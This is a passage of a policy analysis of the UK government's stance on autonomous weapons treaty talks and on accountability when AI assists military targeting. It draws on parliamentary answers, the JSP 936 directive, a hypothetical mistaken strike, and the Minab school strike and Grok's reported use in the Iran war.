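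The Conservatives had opposed a treaty much more bluntly. In 2022 a peer asked whether the government would support negotiating a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement, which ministers already called unacceptable, and to regulate the rest. The Ministry of Defence replied that the UK "does not support calls for further legally binding rules" of that kind. It said that IHL was already robust and that, because states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, a treaty would have to "ban undefined systems" and might severely impede legitimate research. According to Hansard, Baroness Goldie told the Lords that Britain and its partners were "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument". Minor pointed out that by February 2024 the government was describing a possible treaty as "a threat to UK defence interests".

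Labour's ministers have dropped this language. John Healey, Labour's first Defence Secretary after the 2024 election, had gone further in 2021, promising to "lead moves in the UN to negotiate new multilateral arms controls", including for AI. In office, Labour has moved from refusing a treaty to declining to say whether it wants one. This is a real change because the government can now agree to a treaty later without reversing its position. But neither Coaker nor Doughty withdrew the old objections.

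The objection that a treaty would have to ban undefined systems has since become much weaker. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a report by consensus that includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Some 128 countries agreed on the text, according to New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The British delegate "warmly" welcomed the report, so the ministry can no longer easily argue that these weapons are undefined.

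### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted on the issue every year since 2023, first in its disarmament committee. Coaker told the Lords, in a reply published on Parallel Parliament, that the UK "joined 161 other states" in voting for the 2024 resolution on 5 November. The resolution led to informal talks in New York in May 2025, where the UK helped lead a joint statement calling the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, interprets the statement as an attempt to keep the subject in Geneva.

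In September 2025, 42 states declared in Geneva that the GGE's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, but not Britain. This is awkward for the British government because the 42 proposed to negotiate in the CCW, the forum it prefers. A year later, more than 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

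The resolutions also became more demanding. On 6 November 2025 the committee called on CCW members to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation", by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives these totals but not the UK's vote. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Britain therefore did not vote against the 2026 text, though it may have abstained. Even a vote in favour would not have committed it to a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding.

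The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what would follow the GGE's report. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. The UK was not one of them. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested a compromise of thirty days of negotiations over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

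Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters then gave up one element after another to win over the two countries. At about two o'clock on the final night, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force is undecided. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but an Associated Press report in Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also describes a softened agreement and two more years of talks.

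Løvold does not report what the British delegation did in the closed meetings, but the UK got roughly what it had asked for beforehand, at the September meeting. According to the United Nations, it asked there for a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, and its delegate mentioned neither a treaty nor negotiations towards one. Austria, which did not get what it wanted, spoke next and warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing.

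The result is strong evidence against relying on consensus alone, since one government's objection to a verb overrode the wishes of most others. Ministers could reply that Russia remains in the talks, and that a protocol it accepted would be worth more than one it ignored. They have not said what Britain would do if Russia never accepts one. The new talks run until 2028, so Britain could continue what Pollard calls "international dialogue" for two more years without any decision on a treaty.

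## Who is accountable when AI helps choose a target

On 29 January 2026 an MP asked how the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, had assessed AI's possible role in the "targeting decision cycle", the steps from spotting a possible target to attacking it. Pollard replied on 4 February (question 109651) without describing any assessment. He wrote that AI could improve "the speed, accuracy and consistency" with which the forces process information, but that this "does not diminish the requirement for robust human judgement". He added that, when the forces decide to attack, human responsibility and accountability "cannot be delegated to machines". Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange without the MP's name.

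Pollard plainly said that machines cannot bear responsibility. He also implied that some person always does, because responsibility that cannot pass to a machine stays with the people who had it. But he did not promise that the ministry would hold somebody to account if AI helped to kill the wrong people, and he left open whether anyone could identify the responsible person after a strike.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines can't be held accountable, since nobody can punish software or cross-examine it at an inquiry. Enemark called the government's position "an excellent starting point" in evidence published by UK Parliament. Pollard inherited that position from the Conservatives. In November 2021 Lord Coaker, then in opposition, asked Baroness Goldie to say "unequivocally" that humans would always oversee any decision about the lethal use of force. Goldie began her reply with accountability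 instead: "It is not possible to transfer accountability to a machine" (Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021)). Oversight and accountability differ, because a person can be accountable for a strike that nobody supervised.

### What JSP 936 requires

Pollard referred most fully to the rules on 17 October 2025, when an MP asked which ethical frameworks guide military AI (question 80541). He cited JSP 936, which he said "mandates that all AI use cases address specific AI safety, ethical and legal considerations", according to Parallel Parliament. The public part of JSP 936 is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. A cover note describes the whole document as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools staff need to comply are still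 in development.

Staff give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who has to approve the system:

- For minor or moderate risks, the organisation concerned, such as the Army, can approve it and may delegate the decision.
- Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
- Severe or critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a very senior civil servant, or to ministers "by exception".

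AI used in attacks merits "special attention", but the directive appears to require referral to the central policy unit only when the ethical risk is high enough. The risk rating also measures the risk left after safeguards, assuming they work. Officials might therefore rate a targeting tool as moderate because an officer must approve every target. If officers then approve targets without really checking them, the rating was too low, and the wrong people may have approved the tool.

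Each large organisation in the Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and seventeen now have one. Their executive boards send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The officers make sure that their organisation has the right processes. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that they are not responsible for "system-level assurance, or direct operational deployment", so the role does not make them answerable for a bad strike. Local teams manage most risks, and project leaders pass the serious ones upwards.

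The ministry's directive goes further than Pollard's answer in one respect, because it requires staff to identify an accountable person in advance, although the public cannot see the result. For every agreed use of a system, staff must set out where humans are involved and "who is ultimately responsible and accountable". They must also analyse how people and AI divide the work, to ensure that there is "no accountability gap".

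Staff must also label any document or image they made with AI. But the published directive does not require a log of each target that software suggests and what the officer did with the suggestion. Other rules may require one, but the ministry removed references to internal policies before publication. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to the King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*.

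### A strike approved in seconds

Suppose software at a British headquarters marks a building as an enemy command post. The enemy left two years ago, but nobody updated the database. An officer with a long queue of suggestions approves this one within seconds, and the strike kills a family.

The officer who approves a target is accountable for that decision. International humanitarian law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and a few seconds may not be enough. Under JSP 936, a relevant expert "should" carry out extra checks when AI supports an important or risky decision, so a missing check is not automatically a breach. The officer might also have a good defence if the software had been right hundreds of times and headquarters had allowed no time for further checks. The stronger that defence is, the more blame shifts to the senior people who decided how quickly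 targets had to be approved.

The commander decided how many targets to attack in a day, how many people would check them and whether each needed a second source. A commander can be held accountable for those choices without having used the software. Criminal liability is much narrower. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate, and if the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

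The developer answers mainly to the ministry. In a second reply on 17 October 2025, Pollard told an MP that AI bought from outside must meet the same standards as the ministry's own, according to Parallel Parliament. The directive requires staff to make suppliers prove their competence, and to document where training data came from. In this example, though, the supplier could say that the software worked properly and that the ministry gave it an old database. The contract would have to settle that dispute, and the ministry acknowledged in its 2025 report a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms".

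The official who approved the software answers for its risk rating and the evidence behind it. That includes the error rate, because the directive accepts that some systems can "tolerate a level of incorrect specific outputs" if the overall result is acceptable. An official might reasonably approve a tool that is wrong one time in a hundred if people were worse at the same job. If one of those errors kills a family, the official can defend the error rate, but that doesn't explain to the relatives why that house was hit.

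Pollard or another minister would have to explain the strike to Parliament. The minister might never have heard of the software, because only the riskiest systems reach ministers, and only in exceptional cases. MPs could demand an inquiry, a change of policy or even a resignation. This would hold the minister politically accountable, but it would not establish who made the mistake.

### The responsibility gap

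All five people in the example bear some responsibility, but perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to deserve punishment. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The ministry recognises part of the problem in JSP 936, which states that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". That is fair to a junior officer who did not choose the software, but the more people share responsibility, the easier it is for each of them to blame someone else.

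Machine learning makes it harder to trace responsibility. The Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how such a system reached an individual decision, and relies on testing to show how well it performs overall. Testing is a sensible way to decide whether to use a system, but average performance is of little help to an investigator who has to explain one strike.

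The accountability gap is older than AI. Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, which the United States called a "tragic incident". Another strike in Afghanistan in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and was called a "tragic mistake". Military institutions could already describe civilian deaths as nobody's fault in particular. It would be unfair to blame AI for the whole problem, but a government that relies on its existing accountability arrangements needs to show that they work.

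One reply is that the state remains responsible for what its forces do, whatever software they use. That matters a great deal for compensation and for relations between governments, but it doesn't establish Pollard's claim. He wrote of *human* responsibility, and a state can pay compensation without finding out which of its officials failed.

### Reliance on AI in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. At least 157 people died, most of them children, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026); other counts are higher. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that US officials told the New York Times an investigation had found the United States responsible.

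American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and suggesting targets. It helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do*. Planners had more than the roughly 86 seconds per target that this rate implies, because they began earlier and many people shared the work. But officials told Bloomberg that staff had reassessed more than a thousand possible targets in days, a job that took weeks or months in earlier wars.

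Defense One (2026) noted that US policy still required humans to select every target. The school building had once belonged to the military base next door, which had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's sources, quoted by Drone Wars UK, said that some staff at the US command "relied too much" on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information. This form of automation bias is especially awkward for Pollard's position because the humans kept the formal decision but assumed that the software had done the checking.

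Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a competing account, with its sources' conclusion in the title. According to The Decoder, investigators found two main failures: staff missed a note from an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years before, and the military's computer systems did not share information. On this account, better software might have saved the school. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

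These accounts are compatible. Old data caused the error, and people who trusted the software too much had less reason to look for it. For accountability, it is more worrying that the Pentagon had published no report more than six months after the strike, according to Drone Wars UK. The individuals responsible have not been publicly identified, although the state has.

Sometimes there may be no record of whether AI was used in a strike. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026). The British labelling rule might prevent this if staff apply it to target lists and keep the labels with the record of each strike.

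### Whether training is enough

The ministry relies largely on training to counter automation bias. JSP 936 treats training as critical so that users can "calibrate their trust" in a system, including in unusual cases that put the human and the machine under stress. A card in *Principles into Practice* also recommends transparent design and continuous evaluation. These measures probably help. For example, an officer who has seen the software fail in an exercise has a reason to check its recommendations.

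But training cannot give an officer more time. Nolan knew about automation bias and still accepted a bad suggestion from ChatGPT, even without the pressure of war. The Ministry of Defence's 2025 report identifies finding enough suitably qualified and experienced staff as the most significant challenge across the senior officers' statements. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The report describes responsible AI in the ministry as at a "formative stage".

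Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web. General Sir Richard Barrons, a co-author of the Strategic Defence Review, told MPs in July 2026 that it would support decisions "including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". He said AI would manage the data, "supervised by clever people". Drone Wars UK, which quotes this evidence, adds that ministers have exempted a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development from "standard financial and procedural controls". This does not necessarily exempt the taskforce from JSP 936, but ministers should make that clear.

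The strongest argument for the ministry's approach is that commanders can control the conditions that lead to careless approvals. They can limit how many targets each officer reviews, require a second source, and plant false suggestions to see whether anyone catches them. If the ministry made such measures compulsory, an investigator could find that a commander who ignored them had broken a rule. The published directive leaves most of these measures to local judgement.

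### Grok and joint operations

British rules do not govern AI that an ally runs on its own networks. On 12 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, announced that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would run alongside Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. He promised to put leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Days before, Grok had caused an outcry by generating sexualised deepfake images of people without their consent.

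The next day an MP asked Pollard how he had assessed the potential impact on joint US-UK operations. He replied on 21 January that how the US Department of War managed technology in its systems was "a matter for them" (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026). He also described the checks under JSP 936, which apply to systems "deployed in UK defence environments". Allison, the editor of UK Defence Journal, reported that the ministry had "declined to assess" the effect, but Pollard did not say whether it had made an assessment.

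After Pollard gave his answer, a US official swore in an affidavit that Grok had helped fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to The Next Web. The official disclosed this in a legal dispute over a data centre's power supply. Before that disclosure, Pollard's answer may have seemed adequate for an office chatbot.

If an American system sends a proposed target to a British crew, it is a matter for Britain as well as the United States. Under JSP 936, a Responsible AI Senior Officer "must" be satisfied that any AI or related data British forces use from abroad meets British policy. Allies may share AI outputs as well as software, according to the directive, so the rule arguably covers a list of targets. Pollard did not mention the rule. He also did not say whether Britain would be told when AI had helped produce a target proposed by the United States,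 which a British officer would need to know to apply the rule.

Britain can also contribute to strikes without choosing any targets. According to Drone Wars UK, on the day that news of the Minab attack began to circulate, Britain gave the United States permission to use the Fairford base in Gloucestershire for strikes on Iran. JSP 936 covers AI that Britain uses or shares, so it has little bearing on a base that Britain lends. Ministers would still have to answer for the permission, and "a matter for them" would be a poor answer if MPs asked what checks ministers had sought before granting it.

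### What peers have asked

Since July 2024, peers have asked Lord Coaker about a treaty, a UN vote, Palantir and nuclear command. He did not explain in any known reply who would be accountable for a strike that AI had helped to plan. Baroness Helic, a Conservative, raised a related concern in a Lords debate on 5 June 2026, when she warned of systems that could select and attack targets with less and less human intervention (UK Defence Journal, 2026).

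Coaker was most specific about nuclear weapons. When a peer asked about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, he replied on 20 February 2025, "Only the Prime Minister can authorise their use," according to Parallel Parliament. It is therefore clear who would be accountable for that decision. No single person could approve every conventional strike, but the ministry could publish the rank of officer who must approve a target that AI has proposed, and what that officer must check first.
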